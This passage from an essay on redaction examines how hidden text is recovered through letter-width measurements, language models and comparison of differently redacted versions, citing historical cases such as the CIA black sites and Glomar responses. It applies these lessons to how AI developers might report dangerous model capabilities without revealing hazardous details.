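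Bland and colleagues found a more precise clue in the positions of the letters, which a PDF can record to within a few thousandths of a millimeter. When Microsoft Word saves a document as a PDF, it makes tiny corrections to these positions, and the correction to one letter can depend on letters earlier in the line. If someone later redacts a name, the positions of the visible letters after it may still depend on that name. The researchers wrote a program that checks a list of possible names and discards any that would have put the visible letters in different positions.

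They estimate that a typical Word document reveals about 13 bits of information about a redacted surname. Each bit halves the number of candidates, so 13 bits divide the list by about 8,000. To see how often this would be enough, they simulated redactions in newspaper articles, always guessing the most common candidate that fit. These are the results for 10-point type and versions of Word from 2007 to 2016:

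| Hidden item | Candidates on the list | Correct guesses in Times New Roman | Correct guesses in Calibri |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | 509 | 99% | 100% |
| English word | 63,054 | 69% | 88% |
| Surname | 151,671 | 59% | 81% |
| First name and surname | 8.9 million | 20% | 38% |

Calibri reveals more because its letters vary more in width. People with rare names are safer than the table suggests. If every surname were equally common, the 81% would fall to 33%. In a typeface such as Courier, where every character has the same width, the gap reveals only the number of characters, which is about three bits of information about a surname.

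Hidden text was harder to recover from real documents. In three collections of government records with about 58,000 redactions between them, Bland and colleagues found 778 that their program could test. For 422 of these, nothing on the list of candidates fit. Three redactions in records released under the Freedom of Information Act were each narrowed to a single name, but the median there was 494 possible names, out of about 15 billion combinations. Five redactions in a historical archive, all hiding nationalities, were each narrowed to a single answer. The 778 are a minimum, because the program could handle only some of Word's layouts and only the first redaction on a line. The researchers think no redaction of one or two words is secure.

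The method has limits that better software would not entirely remove. It cannot find a name that is not on the list, and may return a wrong one instead. Some words, such as "martian", "templar" and "mineral" in Times New Roman, have identical widths. Digits nearly always share one width, so numbers are hard to recover too. Of 100 redactions the researchers sampled, 17 hid numbers and 26 hid phrases too long to attack. Naccache had also found that more than two or three hidden words in a row would severely limit his technique, and he called whole paragraphs "impossible to tackle".

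### Do language models guess better?

*Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling* (Charpentier and Lison, 2025) describes a system that searches a collection of documents and then uses a language model to fill in each gap. When the collection included the original Wikipedia biographies, the system exactly recovered 80% of the names, dates and other details hidden in them. It recovered about 6% with no documents to search, and about 8% when it could search the rest of Wikipedia but no biographies. The 80% figure therefore mainly shows what happens when an adversary can find another copy of the text, for example in an earlier release.

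Later that year, Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, tried a model that reasons before it answers. They tested it on 127 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, combining its guesses from several attempts:

| Documents the system could search | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| General background | 14.5% | 15.3% |
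| Background and the original judgments | 48.7% | 57.2% |

Reasoning helped much more when the documents already contained the answer. The reasoning model recovered 81.5% of directly identifying details, such as names, when it had the originals, but only 6.6% from general background. These rare details are hard to guess because little in the surrounding text points to one name over another.

These figures may overstate what a model can do with real secrets. The judgments are public, so the model may have seen them in training, and the "general background" included summaries another model wrote from the original cases. But the model had only four billion parameters and is far weaker than today's leading models, so its low scores are poor evidence that a current model would fail. *AgentDoxx* (2026) notes that earlier research had not systematically measured how well frontier models with web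 search identify people in anonymized text.

Guessing from context is probably most dangerous when combined with measurements of the gap. A language model can now do the work that Whelan and Naccache did with a grammar program and their own judgment. In a comment on Schneier's blog post *Using LLMs to Unredact Text* (2024), Maxwell Bland wrote that his team had tried a language model and that it worked like an automated web search. In a number of cases, this was enough to find the true text and confirm what the letter positions had suggested. If 494 names fit a gap, for instance, a model might find that only one belongs to someone who worked in the office the document describes.

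### Which parts of an audit report are exposed?

The redacted items that are easiest to recover from an audit report are short and have few possible values. For example, a report might say that a model "██████ the test", where the hidden word must be "passed" or "failed". According to the letter widths listed by Bland and colleagues, "passed" is about 17% wider than "failed" in Times New Roman, so anyone who measures the gap can tell which word is hidden. In Courier the two words are equally wide, but "yes" is still wider than "no".

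The name of a software tool is nearly as easy to recover if readers can list the likely ones. For surnames in Times New Roman, the width of the redacted text alone, without the extra clues from Word, gave about eight bits of information, enough to shorten a list of candidates by a factor of roughly 300. If the auditor could have used any of forty tools, often only one name will fit the redacted space.

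Measuring a gap reveals less about a hidden number than about other hidden text, but context can still narrow the possibilities. A two-digit gap could hold any of the 90 whole percentages from 10 to 99. If the report also shows that the test had 20 equally weighted questions, only 18 of these are possible, and other scores in the report may rule out more.

A long passage is much safer because the number of possible phrases multiplies with each hidden word. Suppose a hidden phrase has five words and a reader can think of 100 plausible words for each position. That gives ten billion possible phrases, and a clue that cuts the number by a factor of 8,000 still leaves more than a million. With one hidden word, the same clue would usually leave a single candidate. A description of how testers drew out a dangerous ability normally runs to several sentences, so an adversary has little chance of recovering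 the exact words unless they appear elsewhere. But the adversary may not need the exact words if the rest of the report makes the general idea clear.

### Removing the clues

The safest remedy is to delete the sensitive text before laying out the page. Bland and colleagues cite guidance from the US National Security Agency to replace the text in the original Word document before making the PDF. If every deletion gets the same mark, such as "[REDACTED]", neither the mark's width nor the positions of the surrounding letters depend on the deleted text. Each deleted passage should get a single mark, since marking each word separately would reveal the number of words.

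Bland and colleagues think this is probably the only perfectly secure way to keep the layout from revealing the text. Courts and government agencies often can't use it, because they may have to show that they changed nothing outside the redactions. An AI auditor writing a new report has no original layout to preserve, so they can use it with almost no extra work.

A publisher who cannot edit the original can rebuild the file from images of the redacted pages, as the Justice Department did. This removes the text under the boxes, but readers can still measure the width of each gap, though less precisely. When Bland and colleagues simulated this at a common resolution, the number of widths they could tell apart fell from about 2,000 to about 250. Wyatt notes that readers of the Epstein files can still count the missing characters wherever the text is in Courier, by comparing the lines above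 and below. Covering the whole line gives more protection. Using images also makes a report harder to search, but the publisher can make most of it searchable again by running text recognition on the redacted pages.

Another option is to replace the hidden text with something false but realistic. In a small trial, *SurrogateShield* (2026) found that a language model recovered 1.53% of the values behind visible placeholders and none of those behind realistic substitutes. Visible placeholders are still better for audit reports, because the gain is slight and an invented tool or score would mislead honest readers.

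The publisher should then test the finished file. Copying out all the text, or running a program like X-Ray, will catch words left under a box. Testing what readers can guess is harder, but language models can help. *Domain Agnostic Text Redaction from Natural Language Rules using Instruction Tuning* (2026) has a model try to reconstruct the hidden words and counts how many it gets right. In *Towards Quantifying The Privacy Of Redacted Text* (2024), simulated attacks became less effective as a model's predictions got worse, which is some evidence that this kind of test is informative.

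An auditor who counts only correct guesses can underestimate the risk. If a model's best guess is wrong but the right answer is among its top three, an adversary can try all three. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) instead estimates how many candidates a given attacker would be left with, which is closer to what the auditor needs to know. The results of both tests depend heavily on what the model can search, as the difference between 6% and 80% in the Wikipedia experiment shows.

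If the model can still guess the hidden text, making the mark more secure will not help. The auditor has to cut or rewrite the surrounding sentences, which makes the report less useful. *RedacBench* (2026) compared eleven language models as redactors and found this tradeoff between security and usefulness with every model and method tested. When the models could only mask words, they all performed about equally well, which suggests that a more capable model will not make simple masking much safer.

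## What happens when the same material is released more than once?

Hidden text is easiest to recover when another copy of it is public, and publishers often release that copy themselves. Suppose an agency releases a memo that reads "The two sides met in ██████ on May 4." Years later, another official reviews the same memo and releases it as "The two sides met in Geneva on ██████." Each version hides one fact, but a reader who has both knows the place and the date.

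A detail stays hidden only if every version hides it. If each reviewer has a 90% chance of covering a certain detail, and they decide independently, the chance that it is still hidden after seven releases is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. Real reviewers have similar training and rules, so obvious secrets should be more likely to stay hidden than this calculation suggests.

Comparing versions also produces a redaction signal. If a sentence appears in the first version of a report but not the second, a reader can infer that someone regretted publishing it. The removal draws attention to a sentence that may have been one of thousands. Similarly, comparing two scores for the same test, one published before the evaluators withdrew a question and one after, can reveal information about that question.

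### A sentence missing from the Smyth Report

The US Army printed about 1,000 copies of the Smyth Report on its atomic bomb project and released them a few days after the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945. Princeton University Press published a tidier edition in September. Most of the changes were cosmetic, such as giving scientists' full names instead of their initials. But the new edition left out a sentence about how an unforeseen "poisoning" effect, in which fission products interfere with the chain reaction, had very nearly prevented the project's plutonium-producing reactors at Hanford from operating. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had considered this a borderline secret while Henry Smyth was writing the report, and apparently someone had second thoughts about including it after the report came out.

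The Soviets quickly published a Russian translation. It cited the Princeton edition as its main source, yet it included the missing sentence word for word. The American physicist Arnold Kramish noticed this when he reviewed the translation in 1948. He concluded that at least one Soviet technical expert had studied the report in great detail, and that the information was certainly compromised.

The translators must have used more than one edition, since the sentence was not in the one they cited. They may not have needed a rare Army copy, because the British edition of 1945 apparently kept the sentence too. We can't tell from the translation whether the deletion made Soviet reactor designers take the problem more seriously. But anyone with an earlier copy could still read the sentence, and the cosmetic changes around the deletion did not disguise it.

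Comparing versions can also reveal a censor's motives. In the Franck Report of June 1945, scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory argued for demonstrating the bomb before using it on a city. Most people first read the report in a censored version released in May 1946. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, compared that version with a nearly complete original. The censors had changed a description of the bomb as "a million times more destructive" than a rocket to "a thousand times", probably because "a million" was a hint about the hydrogen bomb. In 1946, a foreign scientist with both texts could have learned something from the change. Other cuts were purely political. In 2014, Wellerstein found another copy and read a heavily crossed-out sentence, which warned that using the bomb early and unannounced might lead other nations to see the United States as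 "a nascent Germany" (he was not quite sure of "nascent").

### Filling the gaps in the Senate's torture report

The most thorough public reconstruction of a redacted report concerns the CIA's secret prisons, or "black sites", where the agency tortured terrorism suspects in the years after September 11, 2001. In December 2014, the US Senate's intelligence committee published a redacted summary of its study of the program. The summary listed 119 prisoners but hid the countries involved and many of the dates. A research group called the Rendition Project and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism then spent four years filling the gaps.

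The investigators mostly compared different records of the same events, rather than two versions of one text. The Senate summary often gave a prisoner's name and a rough date but hid the place, while flight records gave places and dates but no prisoners' names. The Rendition Project's *CIA Torture Unredacted* (2019) explains that the investigators began with the dates. The list of prisoners showed the year each man entered CIA custody but not the month or day, and it hid the last digit of the number of days he was held. The width of each redaction narrowed down the month. The list was also in order of arrival, so each man must have arrived no earlier than the man above him. In one example, a prisoner arrived between February 10 and 28, 2003, and stayed for 620 to 629 days, so he must have left between October 22 and November 18, 2004.

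The investigators then examined the hundreds of CIA cables that the summary cited. For cables from overseas, the government had hidden the name of the sending station but left the serial number and usually the time. The hidden names had different widths, so the investigators grouped the cables by width and sorted each group by date. The serial numbers in each group were then in order too, which is good evidence that each group came from a single place. This order also helped to date cables whose time was hidden. For example, cable 10990 from the prison that the Senate called "Detention Site Blue" must have been sent between cable 10985, sent late on March 24, 2003, and cable 10999, sent on the morning of March 26.

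To find the prisons, the investigators used a database of more than 11,000 flights by about 200 aircraft linked to the program. The Senate summary described three transfers of prisoners to Site Blue, and in each case a suspected CIA plane had landed at Szymany, in northeastern Poland, at the right time. The first came from Bangkok on December 5, 2002, the second from Rabat on February 8, 2003, and the third from Kabul on March 7. Three matches from three different cities are hard to explain as coincidence. The summary also used the same codename for the prison throughout, so readers who knew where Site Blue was also knew where everything else described there had happened.

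The CIA had built and used ten prisons, and the investigators matched each one to Afghanistan, Thailand, Poland, Romania, Lithuania or the US base at Guantánamo Bay. They documented 62 operations to move prisoners, and dated the start of custody to within a week for 70 of the 119 men and to within a month for another 46. They also found errors in the official list, and the Senate committee published a corrected one. Journalists had already suggested most of the locations, so the dates and the links to individual prisoners were the larger advance. In 2018, the European Court of Human Rights drew on the findings when it ruled against Romania and Lithuania.

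The investigators could not recover everything. They could not establish the nationalities of 41 prisoners, or what happened to three whom the CIA had handed over to the US military in Afghanistan. When a redaction covered only digits, they could usually tell how many there were but not which ones. According to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's summary of *CIA Torture Unredacted* (2019), they traced the histories of around 100 prisoners "at least to some extent". The Senate committee's full study, which is more than 6,700 pages long, is still classified.

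The government could not have prevented this by redacting the summary more consistently, because it didn't control the other records. Airports, air traffic authorities and charter companies had kept them for their own purposes long before the Senate published the summary.

### How often do reviewers disagree?

Even a single agency can be inconsistent when it reviews the same document twice. The National Security Archive collects pairs of differently redacted US government records, and *Dubious Secrets* (Richelson, Burr and Blanton, 2003) describes some of them. One White House official reviewed the same 1987 email on two dates in June 1994 and cut almost completely different words each time, with only three lines missing from both versions. When the Archive pointed this out, he released the whole email.

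Reviewers can also undo each other's redactions over many years. The National Security Archive (2019) traces a memo on whether the mass killings in Rwanda amounted to genocide. The government released it in full in 2001. In 2003 a reviewer withheld the last paragraph, citing national security. In 2007 another reviewer restored that paragraph but withheld a passage on the first page. In 2012 the Clinton Presidential Library released a fourth version, which restored the passage but withheld the last paragraph again. Someone who had never seen the 2001 release could have put the full text together from the 2003 and 2007 versions.

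Reviewers often don't know what is already public. Defense officials cut nearly 20 pages from a 1961 memo to President Kennedy that the government had previously declassified and published, according to Unredacted's *Annals of Overclassification* (2014). The mosaic argument can make the problem worse. Richelson and colleagues compared two editions of a military directive on reconnaissance and found that officials had deleted more than 100 unclassified items from the later one, including document titles and explanations of terms that were visible in the earlier one. If the officials feared what readers could learn by combining harmless facts, anyone with both editions could now see which facts to combine.

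Inconsistent redaction sometimes serves the public. In 1987 the CIA released a report on death squads in El Salvador with all but a few lines cut. The remaining lines included military leaders' pledges to punish human rights offenders. A fuller version, released in 1993, showed that the authorities had taken only cosmetic action. The cuts in the first version had reversed the report's meaning, and readers could not have known this without the second.

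The Archive has published "hundreds of examples" over the years, but we can't use them to estimate how often reviewers disagree. The Archive campaigns against excessive secrecy and looks for bad decisions, and nobody has counted the documents that reviewers treated the same way each time. The examples do show that disagreement is common enough for a patient reader to exploit, and that it can occur within one agency, even when the same person reviews a document twice.

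Large, hurried releases produce more of these pairs. The Justice Department had 500 reviewers for the Jeffrey Epstein files it released in January 2026. Fowler and Diaz (2026), in *Powerful people, random redactions*, found one presentation that appeared six times with different information blocked out in each copy. Associated Press reporters found names that the department had redacted in one version of a file but left visible in another (PBS, *Government says it's fixing thousands of documents in Epstein-related files*).

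Finding such pairs among about three million pages would once have taken a large staff. *Epstein Files Engine* (Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues, 2026) describes software that the *New York Times* built to set duplicates aside so that reporters could concentrate on new material. It matches pages by the meaning of their text and by a rough fingerprint of how they look. About 28% of the pairs it flagged as duplicates were exact. Some of the others were the same page with different redactions, and these revealed names and details that reporters might otherwise have missed because the differences are subtle. The software found these pairs only as a by-product, so a tool built to look for them would probably do better.

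### Why AI audits multiply versions

AI developers and others describe the same tests many times, even though developers don't publish millions of pages. Suppose a developer's system card says that a model did far better on one hacking task when testers gave it a certain tool. The card names the tool but not the task. A month later the developer decides that naming the tool was a mistake and posts a corrected card without the name. The developer's next risk report also omits the tool's name but lists the five tasks on which tools made the most difference. An outside reviewer who has seen the unredacted report then writes that the most worrying result came from the longest task in the set.

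Each of these decisions is defensible, but a reader who kept the first card knows which tool it was and can tell from the correction that the tool matters. The risk report narrows the task to five possibilities, and if the task lengths are public, the reader can use the review to identify which one it is.

The developer has less control over other versions. A regulator may hold a fuller copy, and if a public records law applies to it, officials who have never spoken to the developer may decide what to cut. Someone may leak a draft. An employee may mention in an interview that the result surprised the team, which also reveals roughly when they found it. With the card, the correction, the risk report and the review, that makes seven sources, which can be compared in 21 pairs, and an eighth would add seven more. Nobody seems to have compared real audit documents systematically, so it is unknown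 whether any have revealed a hazardous capability detail this way.

### What consistency would require

To withhold the same details from every document, a developer would need a central register of everything it has withheld and any related public information. Anyone drafting a new document about the model would check the draft against the register. Outside reviewers and regulators would need to do the same, so the developer would have to show them at least part of it. That is risky, because a thief who obtained the register would find all the hazards in one place, much as the Livermore bomb designers' bibliography would have allowed.

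The safest rule is that each version may reveal more than the last but never less. The newest version then contains everything in the earlier ones, and comparing them reveals only what the publisher used to consider sensitive. The Smyth Report broke this rule, and so did the reviewers of the Rwanda memo. The rule is easiest to follow if the first version is cautious, so the public may have to wait for information that turns out to be harmless.

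If a developer gives a hidden test the same codename in every report, such as "Task 7", researchers can follow a model's progress on it from year to year. But readers can also combine each new fact about Task 7 with the earlier ones, as happened with Site Blue. Changing the codename in each report would prevent this, but would make progress much harder to track.

Requiring consistent redactions can also preserve mistakes. If later reviewers had to copy the first reviewer's cuts, the White House official could not have released his email in full, and a developer could not publish a vulnerability after fixing it. Richelson and colleagues encourage people to appeal refusals because a second reviewer may judge the document differently.

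Leaving a mistaken disclosure in place can be worse than replacing it. By early February 2026, the Justice Department had found information identifying victims on 0.1% of the Epstein pages it had released, or more than 3,000 pages by Fowler and Diaz's calculation. The Department was right to replace those pages, even though anyone who had saved the originals could use the new redactions to find the names. Most people had not saved them, and victims have reason to fear casual readers as well as determined ones.

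If a developer finds a hazardous detail in a system card it has already published, removing the detail keeps it from people who come across the card later but alerts anyone who kept the first copy to it. If the detail would help a novice, the developer should probably remove it, because many later readers could use it. If only an expert could use it, leaving it in may be safer, because the experts most likely to misuse it are also the readers most likely to have saved the original.

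## Can an institution refuse to say whether a hazard exists?

An institution can avoid drawing attention to a deletion by refusing to confirm or deny that there was anything to delete. American lawyers call such a reply a Glomar response, after a ship.

### The ship and the journalist

In the early 1970s the CIA tried to raise a sunken Soviet submarine from the Pacific floor, 16,500 feet down, using a commercial vessel called the *Glomar Explorer*. The attempt only partly succeeded, according to Langbart's *"Neither Confirm Nor Deny" Before the Glomar Explorer* (2024). In March 1975 several news organizations reported that the ship, supposedly a private company's research vessel, belonged to the government. Officials followed CIA director William Colby's advice to say nothing (Unredacted, 2012). The next day the *Los Angeles Times* ran the headline "Administration Won't Talk About Sub Raised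 by CIA."

Other stories described the CIA's efforts to talk journalists out of publishing. Harriet Ann Phillippi, a journalist, filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the agency's records of those efforts. The CIA refused to say whether it had any, because either answer would help show whether it was connected to the ship.

In *Phillippi v. Central Intelligence Agency*, Judge Wright (1976) objected to the procedure the lower court had used to accept this refusal, but did not decide whether the refusal was justified. The lower court had accepted it after reading two secret statements from the government. Wright wanted the CIA to explain its refusal publicly first, in as much detail as it could, and to let Phillippi challenge the explanation. The lower court could then read secret evidence if necessary. Phillippi's lawyers would not see that evidence, so the public stage was their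 only chance to point out weaknesses.

Wright sent the case back. According to *Phillippi v. CIA*, a later D.C. Circuit opinion in the same dispute, the new Carter administration soon dropped the refusal, which gave the Glomar response its name, and acknowledged the CIA's role in May 1977.

### The British duty to confirm or deny

Britain's Freedom of Information Act gives requesters a right to know whether a public authority holds information and a separate right to receive it. The first right creates what the act calls the duty to confirm or deny. Almost every exemption that lets an authority withhold information has a counterpart that lets it refuse to say whether it holds the information. *When to refuse to confirm or deny holding information*, guidance from the ICO, which enforces the act, explains how to use these counterpart exemptions.

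The authority has to show what a yes or a no would reveal. For example, the Greater London Authority refused to say whether it held information about an official car for the mayor, Sadiq Khan. Either answer would have suggested how he traveled, which could help an attacker, and the regulator accepted the refusal. For many exemptions, the authority must also show that the public interest in refusing outweighs the public interest in an answer. It cannot rely on the harm that releasing the documents would do. The Cabinet Office lost a case about the decision to begin a military air campaign partly because it based its argument on the contents of Cabinet discussions.

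A narrow question is more likely to justify a refusal. A regulator asked for all the complaints about banks it received in six months can probably confirm that it holds some without revealing anything damaging. If the request covers only one branch of one bank in the last month, confirming this would reveal that somebody had complained about that branch.

### Giving the same answer when there is nothing to hide

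British prosecutors refuse to say whether they hold information about a person's extradition until that person is under arrest, since a tip-off could let a suspect flee. Suppose 100 people ask whether another country wants them, and five are wanted. If the prosecutors tell the other 95 that they have nothing and refuse to answer the five, those five will know they are wanted. If the prosecutors also refuse to answer ten of the 95, someone who is refused has a one in three chance of being wanted. If they refuse everyone, the chance is 5%, the same as before anyone asked.

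This approach, called pooling, makes cases with and without a sensitive finding look the same from outside. It protects the five sensitive cases only because the other 95 people are also refused an answer, even though theirs would be harmless. The ICO therefore advises authorities to adopt a policy for each type of request and apply it consistently. The same reasoning supports METR's warning to staff not to confirm which AI models they have *no* access to.

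The National Security Agency described the problem to a US court in similar terms. If it said that it had no intelligence on Persons A and B but refused to answer about Person C, listeners could infer that C was a target or had been in contact with one. Judge Millett (2025), in *Project for Privacy and Surveillance Accountability v. United States Department of Justice*, accepted this explanation. Adversaries would also learn from the two denials that they could talk to A and B without the agency listening.

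Computer scientists have studied the same problem in databases that refuse some questions to protect privacy. Their solution is called simulatable auditing, after the title of a 2005 paper by Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim. Suppose a database holds three different secret numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, and has already published that the largest is 9. It refuses any question whose answer would reveal one of the numbers exactly. Someone now asks for the larger of *a* and *b*.

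If *a* or *b* is 9, the answer is 9. The questioner would learn that *c* is smaller, but not which of the other two is 9, so the database answers. If *c* is 9, the answer is some smaller number, such as 7, which would prove that *c* is 9, so the database refuses. But it refuses only in this case, so the refusal also proves that *c* is 9.

A single refusal can reveal even more. *Query Auditing*, a set of university lecture slides by Shmatikov, gives an example with three numbers that add up to 15. If the database refuses to give the largest, all three must be 5, because that is the only case in which the answer would reveal any of them.

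The solution is to decide whether to refuse without looking at the secret numbers. If *q* stands for a question and *a* for a published answer, the decision on the next question may depend only on these:

$$\text{decision}_{i+1} = f(q_1, \ldots, q_i, q_{i+1};\ a_1, \ldots, a_i)$$

The right-hand side does not use the hidden data. The database checks whether *any* numbers that fit the published answers would make the next answer revealing. In the first example, *c* might be 9, so the database refuses to answer whether or not it is. An outsider with the same questions and answers could have predicted, or "simulated", the refusal, and so learns nothing new from it.

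This rule also requires more refusals than necessary. If each of the three numbers is equally likely to be the largest, the leaky rule requires a refusal a third of the time and the safe rule requires one every time. Two-thirds of the safe rule's refusals withhold an answer that would not have revealed any number.

In *Schaerr v. United States Department of Justice* (2023), Judge Rao held that an agency can give a Glomar response, refusing to confirm or deny that records exist, without first searching for them. Judge Millett followed that ruling two years later. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) also lets British authorities refuse without checking. If officials haven't looked, their reply can't depend on what they would have found. However, they may have a fair idea of what is in the files, and they choose which subjects to refuse to discuss. If they start refusing to discuss a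 subject only when something happens, the timing reveals that something has happened.

### Official statements and revealing conduct

A refusal stops working once someone in authority has answered the question. In 2010 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked the CIA for records on the use of drones to kill people. The CIA would not say whether it had any, arguing that an answer would reveal whether it was interested in drone strikes. But President Obama had talked about the strikes in an online forum, and the CIA's director had praised their precision. In *American Civil Liberties Union v. Central Intelligence Agency*, Judge Garland (2013) refused to endorse "a fiction of deniability that no reasonable person would regard as plausible." The CIA could no longer refuse to say whether it had any documents, though it could still argue for keeping their contents secret.

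News reports don't have the same legal effect. *Federal Appeals Court Rejects "Neither Confirm Nor Deny" Defense for Government Secrecy* (2013), by the privacy group EPIC, contrasts the drone ruling with EPIC's own case against the National Security Agency, in which the court found no official acknowledgement despite widespread press coverage. A British tribunal likewise let the police refuse to say whether they held files on a far-right party, even though former officers had discussed infiltrating it in a BBC documentary. The distinction makes sense because an official answer can confirm a rumor, as the government's lawsuit confirmed Howard Morland's guess about the hydrogen bomb. But an adversary who already believes the rumor learns little from confirmation, so a refusal protects less as the public evidence improves.

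Officials can also reveal through their actions what they refuse to discuss. In a tax case involving Los Angeles County, the US government released documents and filed sworn statements saying it had controlled the *Glomar Explorer* since the ship's launch and had used it only for a classified project. After that, the government could no longer refuse to confirm or deny any involvement with the ship, but it still would not say whether it had the records Phillippi wanted.

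### Nuclear weapons at sea

The US Navy has a much older policy of neither confirming nor denying that a particular ship carries nuclear weapons. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the policy emerged in the 1950s to counter protests during port visits in Europe. Officials later justified it as a way to protect ships from attack and complicate Soviet planning.

New Zealand tested the policy after David Lange's Labour government took office in 1984 and banned nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships. The United States asked to send the destroyer USS *Buchanan*. New Zealand officials thought it "most unlikely" to be nuclear armed, but according to The Spinoff's *'Turd in a punchbowl'*, Deputy Prime Minister Geoffrey Palmer considered their advice "inherently ambiguous" because the US policy prevented anyone from being sure. NZHistory's *USS Buchanan refused entry to New Zealand*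 says Lange hoped the Americans would offer a less ambiguous ship. They did not, and his government refused the visit on February 4, 1985.

The *Buchanan* couldn't visit because the policy kept New Zealand from learning whether it carried nuclear weapons. The Wilson Center's *New Zealand's Anti-Nuclear Legislation and the United States in 1985* notes that a rule requiring ships to confirm they were not nuclear armed effectively banned the whole US Navy. If the US had confirmed this for the *Buchanan*, the ship might have docked, but other countries could then have asked why the US would not do the same for the next ship. Instead, the US cut its visible military and intelligence ties with New Zealand within days, and later withdrew its security guarantee. The US Navy did not make another port call until after Vice President Joe Biden announced one in 2016, as Stars and Stripes' *US Navy to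 return to New Zealand after 30-year rift over nukes* (2016) reported.

By then the Navy had found a compromise, which was to disclose its policy for the fleet but not what any one ship carried. In 1992 the government announced that it had removed tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships, attack submarines and naval aircraft. Nukestrat's *The Neither Confirm Nor Deny Policy* (2006), a brief by the nuclear weapons researcher Hans Kristensen, describes a 2006 Navy instruction that confirmed the general policy of not deploying such weapons at sea but forbade personnel to reveal the "presence or absence" of nuclear weapons on any specific ship.

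A general assurance is hard to withdraw quietly. The Navy plans to bring back a sea-launched nuclear cruise missile, and Larsen and Wirtz (2025) ask in *Neither Confirm Nor Deny* whether the Navy's public statements should change. If the Navy stopped saying that it does not deploy nuclear weapons at sea, foreign governments would notice.

### Could an AI developer keep a dangerous capability secret?

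A developer that keeps quiet about a dangerous capability still has to protect people from it, and outsiders may notice the protections. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, including classifiers that block a narrow range of harmful information. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that the company could no longer confidently rule out that its best model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons, including biological ones. As of September 2025, Anthropic had applied the classifiers only to the Opus 4 family.

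Anthropic said that it used these classifiers on any model for which it could not rule out such help. Anyone who knew this could infer from the list of protected models which ones worried the company. In this case, the list revealed little that Anthropic wanted to hide, because the company had announced its reasons and published the results of a trial in which people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher than those with only the internet.

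But a developer would struggle to keep such a finding secret, because biologists would notice that the new model blocked questions the old one had answered. They could not be sure the model was dangerous, since a developer that "cannot rule out" a danger adds safeguards as a precaution, whether the model is probably harmless or definitely dangerous. Still, a new safeguard would raise a sensible reader's estimate of the danger.

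The developer could weaken the signal further by putting the same safeguards on every model, or on every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. If it chose that amount before testing began, the safeguards would not depend on the test results, just as the database's refusals in the safe version do not depend on the secret numbers. But this would inconvenience biologists who use weaker models, and running classifiers costs money.

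Even with uniform safeguards, the developer would struggle to neither confirm nor deny credibly, for three reasons. Anyone can test a public model, including adversaries who find ways around its protections. Most developers have already discussed the dangers of earlier models, so readers would notice a sudden refusal to comment, just as they would notice a missing score. Rivals with harmless models would gain by saying so, until only companies with bad news stayed silent, as with Grossman's unlabeled boxes of apples. An agreement among all the leading developers could prevent this, but each would have a commercial reason to break it.

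A refusal would be more believable for a model that the developer uses only internally, because outsiders cannot test it. They may still learn something if the developer suddenly delays a release or restricts its staff's access. The public also has a particularly strong reason to want an answer about such a model, since no outsider can check its safety.

Developers are more likely to succeed in refusing to answer narrow questions. Before running any tests, a company could announce that it will never say whether a model can complete a particular hazardous task with a particular tool. It could follow this rule for every model and still publish its general conclusions about biological or cyber risk. This is similar to the Navy's compromise, in which it makes a statement about the fleet but does not comment on individual ships.

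### What a refusal can hide

Critics argue that these refusals make it too easy to conceal wrongdoing. The ACLU of D.C.'s *Connell v. CIA* objects that a Glomar response is tempting to abuse because it defeats a request completely without any explanation of why the contents must stay secret. PPSA (2025), the privacy group that lost before Millett, told the Supreme Court that refusing without a search pushes the practice "well past the breaking point". PPSA had asked six agencies for records about surveillance involving 48 current and former members of the congressional intelligence committees, which oversee those agencies.

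The Navy's history supports the critics. Kristensen writes in *Declassified* that American warships routinely violated other countries' bans on nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Some host governments chose not to look too closely, and the refusal to confirm or deny made this easier for both sides. In US courts, someone who suspects misconduct needs tangible evidence of bad faith to overcome an agency's explanation. Rao held that neither general allegations nor past misconduct in unrelated matters was enough. This standard is hard to meet for a requester who can't find out whether the records exist.

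The objection is even stronger for AI safety reports. A request for government files usually concerns one matter among thousands, and an agency can refuse to discuss it without making its other disclosures worthless. But people read a safety report mainly to learn whether the system is dangerous, so if the developer won't say, a detailed account of its testing methods is a poor substitute.

Wright's procedure offers a partial answer. A developer could publish its reasons for refusing, in as much detail as possible, and then let an independent reviewer see the evidence. This would make it harder for the developer to use safety as an excuse to hide an embarrassing result. But unlike a judge, a reviewer the developer invited may have no power to make it disclose anything.

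Developers can also give a less precise answer instead of none. Garland described a range of options for the CIA. The least informative is a "no number, no list" response, in which the agency admits that it has records but won't say how many or what kind. The agency can reveal more by describing the documents by category. The most informative option is an index that describes the documents it is withholding and gives the legal reason for each.

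An AI developer could do something similar with broad numerical bands. Suppose it tests a model on 40 tasks, counts the results that are too hazardous to describe, and reports only whether the count is from 0 to 4, from 5 to 9, and so on. A reader who sees the lowest band knows there were at most four such results, but not whether there were any. If zero had its own category, the report would reveal whether a hazard existed. The developer also has to choose the bands before testing and use them for every model, since a band chosen afterwards could reveal something about the result.

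Even if a developer reports only the band a count falls in, readers can sometimes work out the exact count when it moves into another band. Suppose the developer retests one task after an update and reports that the count has moved from the lowest band to the next. If the other 39 results are unchanged, the count must have risen from four to five, and the retested task must be the new hazard. Wider bands make such crossings rarer but give honest readers less information.

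Another option is to report overall risk in bands. A rating of "low" could cover both a model that cannot do something harmful and a model that can but has safeguards strong enough to prevent it. Most of the public would learn roughly what they wanted to know, and an adversary could not tell which models were worth attacking. But the difference would matter if a thief copied the more capable model and removed its safeguards, and readers would have had no warning. A safety researcher also could not check the rating without knowing whether it depended on the model's limited abilities or on its safeguards. Developers should therefore say whether a model has crossed a broad danger threshold, and use bands or refusals only for the specific tasks and methods behind that judgment.

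## What happened when dangerous findings were announced with the details removed?

Scientists and software makers have often announced a danger while withholding the details needed to reproduce it. The results have depended on how much the announcement revealed and whether anyone could use the delay to prepare.

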